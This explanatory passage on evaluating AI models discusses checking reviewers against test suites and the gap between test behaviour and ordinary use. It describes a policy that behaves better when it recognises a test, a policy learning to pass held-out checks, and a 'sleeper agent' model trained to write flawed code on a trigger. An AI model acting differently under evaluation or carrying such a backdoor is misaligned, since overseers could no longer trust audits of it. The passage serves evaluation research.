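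The best check on reviewers is an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as whether a program passes a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues could measure their reviewers' mistakes only because each programming problem came with such a set, 34 tests on average. The developer has to keep these checks out of training, or the policy may learn to pass them too. Reviewers who reliably spot malicious code may still miss dangerous medical advice, which no such test can detect.

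### Test behaviour and ordinary use

Perfect labels would still describe only the outputs that the evaluator collected. If a policy recognizes tests and fails 1% of the time during them but 5% of the time in ordinary use, a random audit of test outputs converges to 1%. Models can behave differently in response to a cue. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

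Test results can mislead even when the policy doesn't recognize the test, as Anthropic's experiments with training on ethical dilemmas showed. Auditing ordinary conversations avoids both problems, but it requires reviewers to read what users wrote.
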